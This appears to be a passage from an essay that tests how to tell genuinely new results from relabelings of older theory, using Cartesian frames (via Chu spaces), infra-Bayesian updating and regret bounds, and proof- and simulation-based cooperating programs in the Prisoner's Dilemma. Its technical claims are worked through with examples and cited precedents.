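There are four worlds, so there are 16 sets of worlds, and each set represents a property that the world might have. The set {ur, us}, for example, is the property that the agent has an umbrella. Garrabrant defines three things an agent might be able to do with a set S:

- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
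- The agent can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- The agent can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.

This agent can ensure seven sets: {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, the four sets of three worlds, and the set of all four worlds. It can prevent their complements, which are {nr, ns}, {ur, us}, the four sets of one world, and the empty set. Only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are on both lists, so the agent controls only whether it has an umbrella.

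Observation is harder to define, because the frame contains no senses or signals. Garrabrant defines it by what an agent can make its choices depend on. An agent can observe S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever that world is in S, and the same world as a₁ whenever it is not. Rain is the set {ur, nr}. To observe it, the agent would need an option that matches "umbrella" in the rain and "no umbrella" in the sun. The matrix has no such row (ur, ns), so the agent can't observe rain. It can observe only the empty set and the set of all worlds.

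Now let the agent see the weather before it chooses, which adds two conditional policies.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us |

Every combination of entries from the rain and sun columns now appears as a row, so the agent can observe both rain and its complement, sun. It can ensure nine sets: the four rows, the four sets of three worlds, and the set of all four worlds. It can prevent the complements of these nine sets, and it controls four sets, including {ur, ns}, the property that the agent has an umbrella exactly when it rains.

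The agent still does not control the rain. Garrabrant proves that an agent can never control what it observes, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose the agent observes S, and that under some environment option e, the agent's option a₀ leads outside S and a₁ leads inside it. The agent must then have an option that copies a₀ inside S and a₁ outside it. If this option led inside S under e, it would have to copy a₀, which leads outside. If it led outside, it would have to copy a₁, which leads inside. Both cases are impossible, so when S is observable, the environment's option alone determines whether the outcome is in S. But to control S, the agent needs one option that always leads inside S and another that always leads outside it, so its own choice would have to make a difference under every environment option.

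The definition sometimes departs from ordinary usage. Garrabrant adds a third environment to the frame, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. By his definition, the agent can observe the meteor, because all its options lead to the same world in that column, so each option matches every other there. For the same reason, an agent with only one option observes everything.

### Which parts translate without loss

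A Chu space has a set of points, a set of states and a matrix of values. Renaming the points "agent options", the states "environments" and the values "worlds" gives a Cartesian frame with the same matrix, and reversing the renaming gives back the Chu space. Translating Garrabrant's other definitions requires the standard maps between Chu spaces, called morphisms. A morphism from a frame C to a frame D sends each option of C's agent forward to an option of D's agent, and each environment of D back to an environment of C. Pairing C's option with the environment sent back must give the same world as pairing the option sent forward with D's environment. The morphism acts as an interface that lets C's agent play against D's environment.

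| In Cartesian frames | In Chu spaces |
|---|---|
| Swapping agent and environment | Taking the dual, which transposes the matrix |
| Ensuring S | There is a morphism from the space with one point and a state for each value in S |
| Observing S | Apart from duplicate rows and columns, the space is a product of a part inside S and a part outside S |
| C is a subagent of D | Every morphism from C to the space ⊥ passes through D |

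*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* gives the translation of "ensuring" and proves that it agrees with the first definition. A morphism from the one-point space must pick out a single row of C, and the matching condition forces that row to lie inside S.

The translation of "observing" uses the product of two Chu spaces. The product's points are pairs of points, one from each space, and its states are the states of both spaces put side by side. In the umbrella example, the rain column on its own is a frame with two options, and so is the sun column. Their product has 2 × 2 = 4 rows, and Garrabrant shows that it is the matrix with conditional policies. The same argument works for any observable S. The columns divide into those inside S and those outside it, and a row of the product is a pair of options, one for each group. Because S is observable, the original frame already has a row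 with the same entries.

The space ⊥ in the last row has a point for every world and a single state, so its agent can simply pick the world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper that presents part of the framework to philosophers, distinguish two simple kinds of subagent. An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. The agent without a weather report is an additive subagent of the one with a report, since deleting the last two rows of the larger matrix gives the smaller one. A multiplicative subagent is like a member of a team, for whom the choices of the other members become part of the environment. Suppose one person decides what to do if it rains and another decides what to do if it is sunny. The first person's frame is then:

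| | Rain | Sun, partner takes umbrella | Sun, partner leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella if it rains | ur | us | ns |
| No umbrella if it rains | nr | us | ns |

This person controls nothing, because their choice makes no difference when the sun shines, but they can prevent a walk in the rain without an umbrella. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every case of subagency combines the two kinds. The larger agent first gives up some of its options, and the subagent is then a member of the team that remains.

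All of these definitions pass Felleisen's test. One can replace "observable" or "subagent" with its definition in terms of Chu spaces wherever it occurs, without changing the rest of the sentence. The framework is therefore a definitional extension of Chu-space theory, which adds no expressive power and requires no further assumptions. The translation leaves out only the interpretation. Nothing in the mathematics requires the rows to represent an agent's choices, and transposing the matrix turns every claim about the agent into one about its environment.

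Translating an ordinary decision problem into a frame loses much more. A decision tree shows what the agent sees before it acts and which actions are available then. The four-row matrix does not record whether carrying an umbrella is a basic action or a policy made up of "match the weather" and "do the opposite". Garrabrant left this open on purpose because he wanted to derive inputs and outputs instead of assuming them. The matrix can also be far larger than the tree. With two actions and 30 possible weather reports, the tree needs 60 action branches, but the matrix needs 2³⁰ rows, more than a billion. Frames also have no probabilities, so they cannot express the claim that an agent maximizes expected utility. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding probabilities as future work.

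The definitions of observable and subagent seem to be new uses of Chu-space theory, even though that theory could always have stated them. Garrabrant and colleagues call the ability to model how different agents' actions are related "a novel contribution" of Cartesian frames. Mathematicians who think of a Chu space as a generalized topological space, with points and open sets, have no obvious reason to ask what a point can observe or which team it belongs to.

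But Chu-space theory is the closest earlier theory only for the formalism. Garrabrant also lists game theory as a source, and describes much of the work as trying to recover a game's tree from its matrix. Game theorists had long studied which outcomes a player can force regardless of what the others do, which is the idea behind ensuring. They had also defined what a player knows from the matrix alone, by requiring that the player be able to combine any two strategies, much as the definition of observables does. Observables therefore have a weaker claim to novelty than subagents. To show that subagents are only a renaming, the reviewer would need to find an earlier account of how one agent can be part of another.

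## Checking for new theorems, tested on infra-Bayesianism

A successful translation shows that an older theory could have stated a claim, but not that anyone had proved it. The reviewer therefore takes the new theory's theorems one at a time, translates each back into the older vocabulary, and asks whether a known proof delivers it. Each theorem then falls into one of four kinds:

- Restatement: the translated theorem already appears in the older literature, as the "Span Law" appears in any geometry textbook.
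- Corollary by translation: the translated theorem may never have appeared in print, but it follows from published theorems by routine steps. Once points have coordinates, Pythagoras's theorem immediately gives x² + y² = 1 for the points at distance 1 from the origin.
- New answer: the older theory could state the question, but nobody had asked it, or the known theorems don't settle it. Pythagoras's theorem does not settle whether √2 is a ratio of whole numbers.
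- New statement: no sentence in the old terms has the same meaning. Shannon's noisy-channel theorem is a new statement relative to statistical mechanics, which has no encoder or receiver.

The hardest part is telling a corollary from a new answer. The reviewer can try the closest known proof on the translated statement and look for the step that fails. The theorem is a corollary if a change of notation fixes that step, and a new answer if the fix needs a lemma that nobody had published. A better rate than the old proof can give also counts as a new answer. Sometimes only the question is new. Anyone working in Chu-space theory could always have stated Garrabrant's theorem that an agent never controls what it observes, and the proof takes a few lines, so most of the credit is for asking the question.

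New statements are easier to recognize, but anyone can produce one by defining a term and proving something trivial about it. A theory may contain many such statements and still be a conservative extension, meaning it proves nothing new in the old vocabulary.

### Sets of priors and Ellsberg's urn

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020. They first presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, posted on a forum under the usernames Diffractor and Vanessa. Their starting point is that guarantees about Bayesian learning usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. An agent inside the world can't have such a hypothesis, because the world contains the agent and possibly other, more complex agents.

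An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a partial description of the world, such as "every other bit is 0". It corresponds to the set of all probability distributions that fit the description. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over this set, as if an adversary picked the distribution. Diffractor and Vanessa call this adversary Murphy.

Both the sets of distributions and the worst-case rule are older than infra-Bayesianism. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) recounts that Levi introduced the name "credal set" for a belief expressed as a closed, convex set of distributions, and that Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability on these sets. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule, known as maxmin expected utility, from axioms about preferences. Engineers use a similar idea in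 robust Markov decision processes, where an agent moves between states and nature picks the probabilities of each move from a set.

Ellsberg's urn illustrates the rule. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of red is 1/3, and the probability b of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet that pays $100 | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
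| Red | 100/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | 100b | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 100(1 − b) | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | 200/3 | $66.67 |

People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single prior explains both preferences, because the first requires the probability of black, b, to be less than 1/3 and the second requires it to be more than 1/3. The maxmin rule gives both preferences.

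In the master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) works through a version with two urns and points out that the rule has the same mathematical structure as a two-player zero-sum game. The opponent only represents the agent's caution about uncertainty it cannot quantify. An infra-Bayesian theorem about a single choice with a fixed credal set may therefore restate a result from economics or game theory.

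### How an update can reverse a plan

Economists have more difficulty saying what the agent should do after it learns something. Suppose it will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing between red and black, and that a yellow ball pays $100 whatever it chooses. A plan to choose red is then a bet on red or yellow, and a plan to choose black is a bet on black or yellow. The agent plans to choose black, which guarantees an expected $66.67 instead of $33.33.

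The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set, the probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red now has an expected payoff of at least $33.33, while the expected payoff of a bet on black could be as low as $0, so the agent abandons its plan. Its choices are dynamically inconsistent, because what it chooses after the update differs from what it chose when planning for every contingency in advance.

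Kovach (2021), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, calls this method full Bayesian updating and contrasts it with maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors that made the observation most probable. For the urn, that leaves the prior with b = 2/3, so black then has a probability of 2/3 and the agent sticks to its plan. But if a yellow ball pays nothing, the original plan is to choose red, and maximum likelihood updating makes the agent switch to black. Kovach proposes a rule in which the agent updates every prior whose likelihood passes a threshold, and both methods are special cases of this rule.

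No rule that uses only the priors and the observation can make the agent follow both plans, because these are the same in both cases. Only the payoff for yellow differs, and the agent now knows that the ball is not yellow.

Diffractor and Vanessa solve this by attaching a constant to each distribution. When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, it deletes yellow from each prior without rescaling the rest, which leaves a measure (like a probability distribution, but with a total that need not be 1) of 1/3 for red and b for black. The constant is the expected payoff from the deleted part, or 100(2/3 − b) if yellow pays $100. The two choices then have these values:

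Red: 100/3 + 100(2/3 − b) = 100(1 − b), which is $33.33 in the worst case.

Black: 100b + 100(2/3 − b) = $66.67 for every b.

The agent keeps its plan to choose black. If yellow pays nothing, every constant is zero. Red then guarantees $33.33 and black guarantees nothing, so the agent keeps its plan to choose red. A last step rescales all the values together without changing their order.

The constant can also depend on what the agent would have done. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees a fair coin and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5 in either environment, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25.

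After the coin lands heads, an agent without constants can guarantee nothing by either answer, so it has no reason to prefer "tails". With constants of 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, which are what it would have earned on average from the coin landing tails, saying "tails" guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" guarantees 0.25. If the agent had mistakenly planned to say "heads" when the coin landed tails, the constant for COPY would be 0. Saying "tails" would then guarantee nothing and saying "heads" would still guarantee 0.25, so "heads" would be the better answer.

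In 1993 Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed an update rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one. It compares two options after an event by giving both the same payoffs in the cases that did not happen, then applying the original preferences. They stated the rule in terms of preferences and had no measures with constants. Because the rules are equivalent, the theorem that the update preserves earlier plans is at most a corollary by translation. The constants are still a useful reformulation, because updating produces another set of measures with constants, which the agent can update again. Claims about nonzero constants would count as new statements relative to credal sets alone, but the 1993 paper is a closer precedent.

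Epstein and Schneider's recursive multiple priors, from 2003, also avoid reversals, but for the urn they require an additional prior, which the infra-Bayesian update does not. Their theory keeps full Bayesian updating but requires the set of priors to include every combination of a possible probability for an observation and a possible belief after it. For the urn, that means adding a prior in which yellow has probability 0 and red is certain. The agent then prefers red both before and after the observation, but it has given up the knowledge that only 30 of the 90 balls are red.

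Diffractor and Vanessa also apply the worst-case rule to environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor fills a box according to the choice it expects. They include one environment for each policy the predictor might expect, and each environment gives the agent infinite reward if it ever departs from the prediction. The worst case is therefore always an environment in which the prediction is right. This works only for policies that don't randomize. Economists working with sets of priors had no obvious reason to ask which problems can be encoded this way, so theorems on that question are more likely to be new than theorems about updating.

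### Regret bounds for learners

The strongest candidates concern learning. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and observes an outcome that determines its reward. In Kosoy's version each arm has a credal set, which the learner does not know. On every round, an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and may take the whole history into account. Let V be the highest expected reward per round that a learner who knew the credal sets could guarantee. The regret over T rounds is

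R(T) = T × V − (the learner's expected total reward).

A regret bound limits R(T) for every adversary. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T.

Kosoy gives the example of setting traffic lights for a city where the expected number of leisure trips is fixed but drivers divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. Standard stochastic bandits don't fit, because they assume each arm has a fixed average reward. Adversarial bandits drop that assumption, but they don't fit either, because there are infinitely many possible settings and a small change in one may cause a large change in traffic.

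With finitely many arms, a regret bound is a corollary by translation. Adversarial bandit algorithms guarantee regret of about √(KT) over T rounds with K arms, relative to the best single arm in hindsight. On average, that arm earns at least as much as the arm with the best guarantee, V, so regret relative to V is no larger.

The known proof fails for infinitely many arms, and Kosoy's main theorem covers such a case under four assumptions:

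- Each credal set restricts only the expected outcome.
- The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes no faster than the outcome does.
- Each hypothesis is a point in a space of Z dimensions, and the equations are also linear in that point.

When the possible outcomes form a finite list, the bound is

Õ(Z² × (1/S + 1) × R × √(WT)),

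where Õ hides logarithmic factors and W is the number of independent equations. S is small if the solutions of the equations barely touch the set of possible outcomes, and R depends on how the hypotheses are scaled. Kosoy proves that no bound of this form can leave out S or R. Replacing the equations with inequalities can also make learning much slower. In one family of problems, whose arms lie on a sphere in D dimensions, regret approaches T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is √T for D = 5 but T^0.9 for D = 21.

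Parts of this had precedents. In the special case of stochastic linear bandits, Dani, Hayes and Kakade had already obtained regret proportional to Z√T, which is better than Kosoy's Z²√T. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband had studied a learner who repeatedly plays a game with unknown payoffs against an adversary, and had measured regret in the same way. Kosoy's setting includes theirs, and for games with a suitable gap between good and bad strategies, it gives regret that grows only like ln T. This result is new, but its practical use is doubtful because the bound has a factor of (mn)^(17/3) when the players have m and n moves, or about 255,000 when each has three.

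*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) reduced the factor of Z² to Z, in line with the classical result, by generalizing the decision-estimation coefficient. This coefficient measures how hard a class of problems is to learn by the regret per round that a learner can't avoid on models it can't yet tell apart from its current estimate. Appel and Kosoy extended the version developed in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023), which covers models that assign a single distribution to each action.

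Their proof does not carry over, for two reasons. First, the original algorithm gives no guarantee for models too far from the current estimate, so Appel and Kosoy defined a "fuzzy" coefficient that gives such models partial weight. Second, an accurate estimate can now be too optimistic. For example, the true model might guarantee a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm that always gives a reward of 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the model, but it overstates the reward in every round.

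Appel and Kosoy therefore built an estimator that works like a prediction market. One bettor represents each model, and another profits whenever the estimates are too optimistic. The market odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can profit forever, which limits both kinds of error. Since the older proof needed these repairs, the resulting theorems are new results and not corollaries of the classical ones. Their upper and lower bounds are further apart than the classical ones, which makes them weaker in that respect. They still show that regret can't be kept to a power of T below 1 if the fuzzy coefficient shrinks too slowly, and that it can if the coefficient shrinks fast enough and the learner can estimate well enough.

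Appel and Kosoy also improve on a 2020 result about robust Markov decision processes, which Tian and colleagues had presented as a theorem about learning zero-sum games. The earlier regret bound is Õ(H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3)) over T episodes of H steps, where S is now the number of states and A is the number of actions. The new bound is Õ(H√(S³AT)), under the assumption that the total reward in an episode is limited. That assumption accounts for one factor of H. If we ignore that factor, constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

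A critic could object that low regret relative to V is too easy to achieve, since V assumes the worst case. Appel and Kosoy reply that the more demanding comparison, with the best choice in hindsight, is sometimes hopeless. Tian and colleagues found a family of robust decision processes in which that kind of regret grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Appel and Kosoy add that their learner still benefits when the environment is better than the worst case. If several models are true of the environment, the learner's average reward approaches or exceeds the highest reward that any of them guarantees.

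None of these bounds uses the constants that Diffractor and Vanessa introduced for updating. The theorems are about ordinary credal sets, so they could have been stated using only concepts from imprecise probability and bandit theory. A critic is therefore right that the belief model and the update rule are largely old, but the theorems about learning are not just earlier results under new names.

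Neither Kosoy's thesis nor the paper with Appel shows how to compute the learner's choices efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak showed that a learner can achieve Õ(√T) regret in polynomial time when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and the space of solutions to the equations (a line, plane or larger space) is never close to being tangent to the ball of outcomes. Up to logarithmic factors, no learner can do better. This limit is a corollary by translation, because stochastic linear bandits are a special case and their known lower bound of √T carries over.

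In the special case, replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its counterpart in more dimensions), or the ball of arms with a general polytope, makes the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Finding the best arm is then hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. In another of the paper's examples, finding the best arm is easy with that knowledge, but learning is still hard.

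Kosoy and Pathak disclose that they proved a bound of T^(2/3) mostly by themselves, and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then used their notes to improve it to √T. The model's contribution makes it harder to decide which steps count as routine. A model available in 2026 may quickly derive results that specialists in 1989 or 2003 would have struggled to prove, so the reviewer should judge a step by the methods available at the date fixed for the older theory.

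## Checking for new constructions, tested on programs that cooperate by proof

A construction is easier to test for novelty than a definition. Once an algorithm or a strategy is written out, a reviewer can check its properties and search the older literature for an object that shares them. If the search fails, a critic who still calls the new theory a relabeling has to say what it relabels. A proof that an object exists, without a description of it, gives the reviewer less to compare. Shannon, for example, proved that certain codes exist but could not describe them.

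The reviewer lists the properties claimed for the new object, then asks whether the older theory had an object with all of them and, if not, whether its standard methods could have produced one with little work. The list should contain properties that people had reason to want before the object existed, and leave out how the object works. Including "works by searching for proofs", for example, would rule out a program that does the same job another way.

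### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more, whatever the other player does. Two players who choose independently therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

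In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. He called a set of programs a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program. His example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and so gets at most 1. McAfee had described such a program in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

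Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem", which describes which payoffs equilibria can produce. In any game, a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that some choice of strategies would produce, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if all the others tried to minimize that player's payoff.

These programs are weak because they compare text. If the second player adds a comment to the code, the program runs exactly as before, but the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and both payoffs fall from 3 to 1. A single extra space has the same effect, as Howard had noticed. If two designers choose independently among ten equally good versions, their programs match one time in ten, and each designer's expected payoff is only 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. A more useful program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written.

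### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, LaVictoire and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, presented a program of this kind, called FairBot. It looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, using the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of whole numbers that can also describe how programs run. If there is a proof, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If PA proves only true statements, an opponent can't exploit FairBot by defecting, because PA can't prove that a defecting opponent will cooperate.

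It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each seems to need evidence that the other will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

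The answer comes from a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable in PA" and PA ⊢ P for the claim that PA proves P. Then:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P itself. A consistent system can therefore prove this implication only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the implication sounds like something a trustworthy system should be able to prove about any statement, including false ones.

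The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. Then PA proves "if S is provable, then P". PA can also verify the proof of S, so it proves that S is provable, and therefore it proves P. Since P is provable, the theorem's assumption implies that P is true. This shows that if S is provable, then P. That statement is equivalent to S, so S is provable, and P follows.

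Now take two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first program cooperates if B is provable, so PA ⊢ (□B → A).
2. The second cooperates if A is provable, so PA ⊢ (□A → B).
3. Let P be "A and B". If P is provable, so are A and B separately, and by steps 1 and 2 both are true. So PA ⊢ (□P → P).
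4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ P.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and then cooperates itself. The argument uses only the fact that each program cooperates if the other's cooperation is provable, so the programs can be written in different languages or search for proofs in different orders.

The theorem can also imply mutual defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, define a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The same argument with the two moves exchanged implies that two copies with a large enough limit on proof length defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

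FairBot belongs to a larger class that Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's choice depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent acts against it and against certain simpler agents. They proved that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that the two always act alike. The text-comparing program lacks this property, because it cooperates with itself but not with an equivalent program whose text differs.

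Another modal agent, PrudentBot, does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, although it could get 4 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. It therefore defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with FairBot. The second condition is necessary because FairBot provably cooperates with any modal agent that provably cooperates with it. Such an agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot by looking only at their moves against itself.

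### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above is not a program in the usual sense, because no algorithm can always determine whether a statement is provable. If there is no proof, the search may never end. Critch therefore limited FairBot to proofs of at most k characters, and it defects if it finds none. If k is too small for any relevant proof, two such programs defect against each other.

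Löb's theorem does not apply directly to these programs, because its proof freely moves from "S is provable" to "it is provable that S is provable". With a limit, each such step needs a longer proof, and the argument could exceed the limit before reaching its conclusion. Critch proved a version that keeps track of the lengths. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. If

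PA ⊢ for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold above which PA proves p(k) for every k. The allowance f(k) has to grow fast enough to cover the extra steps. With an efficient way of encoding proofs, this only means growing faster than the logarithm of k, since it takes about log₂ k binary digits to write k down. A limit of a billion characters, for example, takes only 30 digits to write.

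If p(k) is the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself, it follows that FairBot cooperates with itself for all large enough k. Critch extended this to pairs of different programs with different limits, as long as both limits are large enough. He expected other modal agents to have bounded versions too, but six years later he and his colleagues still considered it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to prove this for all of them.

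### Cooperation by simulation

Instead of proving what its opponent will do, a program can run the opponent's program and see. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move.

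When two of these programs meet, each run has a probability ε of ending the chain and a probability 1 − ε of starting another run. The probability that the chain continues past n runs is therefore

(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which approaches zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The average number of runs is 1/ε. For ε = 0.1, that is 10 runs, and the chance of needing more than 50 is about 0.5%. The last run always returns "cooperate", and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate.

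To see whether a player could gain by submitting something else, suppose that a rival program cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, since the rival can't tell a simulation from the real game. In the payoff table, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and 1 from defecting, so the rival's expected payoff is

3q + (1 − p) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

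If ε is at most 2/3, the rival can do no better than to cooperate every time. For example, when ε = 0.1, always cooperating earns the rival 3 and always defecting earns it 1.3.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Each simulation takes the place of an earlier round. He also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for games played only once.

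*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs based on proof can cooperate with programs based on simulation. Let F be the statement that FairBot cooperates with the simulating program, and E the statement that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot. By FairBot's code, □E → F. The simulating program cooperates either by chance or by copying FairBot, so F → E. Together these give □E → E, so by Löb's theorem E is provable and both cooperate. The simulating program also cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot needs a small change. PrudentBot must accept opponents whose probability of defecting against DefectBot is at least some threshold, and that threshold can't be higher than 1 − ε.

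Simulation is harder with three players. If each program acts immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others, each run starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. For ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the simulations tend to multiply. The probability h that they all end is the smaller solution of h = ε + (1 − ε)h², which is ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below ½. For ε = 0.1, the process halts one time in nine.

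*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this problem by having each program first use random numbers to pick its round in an imaginary repeated game. Each program then runs all the programs with the initial random numbers removed, so that each simulated program is in an earlier round. The number of rounds is finite, so the simulations end. The programs also have to store results instead of recomputing them, or the expected running time can be infinite.

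If all the programs can read the same random numbers, their expected payoffs are ε times the total payoffs in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Most of the folk theorem for these programs therefore follows by translation from the theory of repeated games. The new part is the construction of programs for which the translation holds.

Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every equilibrium in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate, a lone defector gets 14, and all three get 9 if two of them hire lawyers. Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability ¾, based on a random number that stays the same throughout its simulations. Each of the other two programs then observes a defection with probability ¾, independently of the other and of what the pirate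 actually does. If they respond to defection by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and the pirate gets 9. When they don't both hire lawyers, the pirate gets an average of ¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10 = 13. The pirate's expected payoff is 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. If they respond by defecting instead, the pirate still expects about 10.66, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

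### Which property was new, and whether it needed logic

| Program | Cooperates with its own kind when the code differs | Never cooperates with a defector | Halts when it meets its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Not as an ordinary program |
| FairBot with a length limit | Yes, if the limit is large enough | Yes | Yes |
| Simulation | Yes | No, it does so with probability ε | With probability 1 |

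FairBot added cooperation that doesn't depend on matching text. Game theorists had generalized program equilibrium in other ways before 2014. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2009) allowed a wider range of programs and reduced their payoffs according to how long they ran, but Critch classes its examples as fragile in the same way as Tennenholtz's. A 2012 paper by Peters and Szentes is closer to FairBot because its players submit logical formulas that can refer to each other. To show that FairBot was not new, a critic would need to find a formula in that paper that cooperates with others because of what they do, regardless of how they are written.

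FairBot extends the theory of program equilibrium, because standard methods probably could not have produced it with little work. A logician could fairly call the proof of cooperation a corollary, since Löb's theorem was almost sixty years old and the proof takes only four steps once FairBot is defined. But game theorists did not routinely use provability logic, and the wrong guesses that Critch collected suggest that the result was not obvious even to people who knew some logic. Howard had also noticed the problem with text comparison 26 years earlier. Some of the credit for FairBot belongs to Vladimir Slepnev, whose unpublished work was the source of the idea, according to Oesterheld.

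The simulating program shows that robust cooperation between two players does not require logic, so Löb's theorem is not what makes it possible. FairBot is still new, because the simulating program came later. Jessica Taylor had posted a similar program online before Oesterheld's paper, but hers relied on an idealized oracle to predict the opponent.

The logic did provide cooperation without any risk of exploitation. Two programs that simulate each other can finish only because one of them eventually cooperates without checking, and a defector can exploit that. For ε = 0.1, Oesterheld's program averages 0.9 against DefectBot, while FairBot gets 1. Oesterheld's program also cooperates with CooperateBot, which PrudentBot exploits. Oesterheld discussed ways to avoid this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *49* (2026).

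Researchers still disagree about whether proof or simulation is more practical. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network, whereas simulation only requires running it. Critch and colleagues respond to a related claim, that simulation takes less computation. They argue that a proof search can be more efficient if it starts with hypotheses that would cut short the programs' reasoning about each other.

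## Checking for newly solved problems, tested on logical induction

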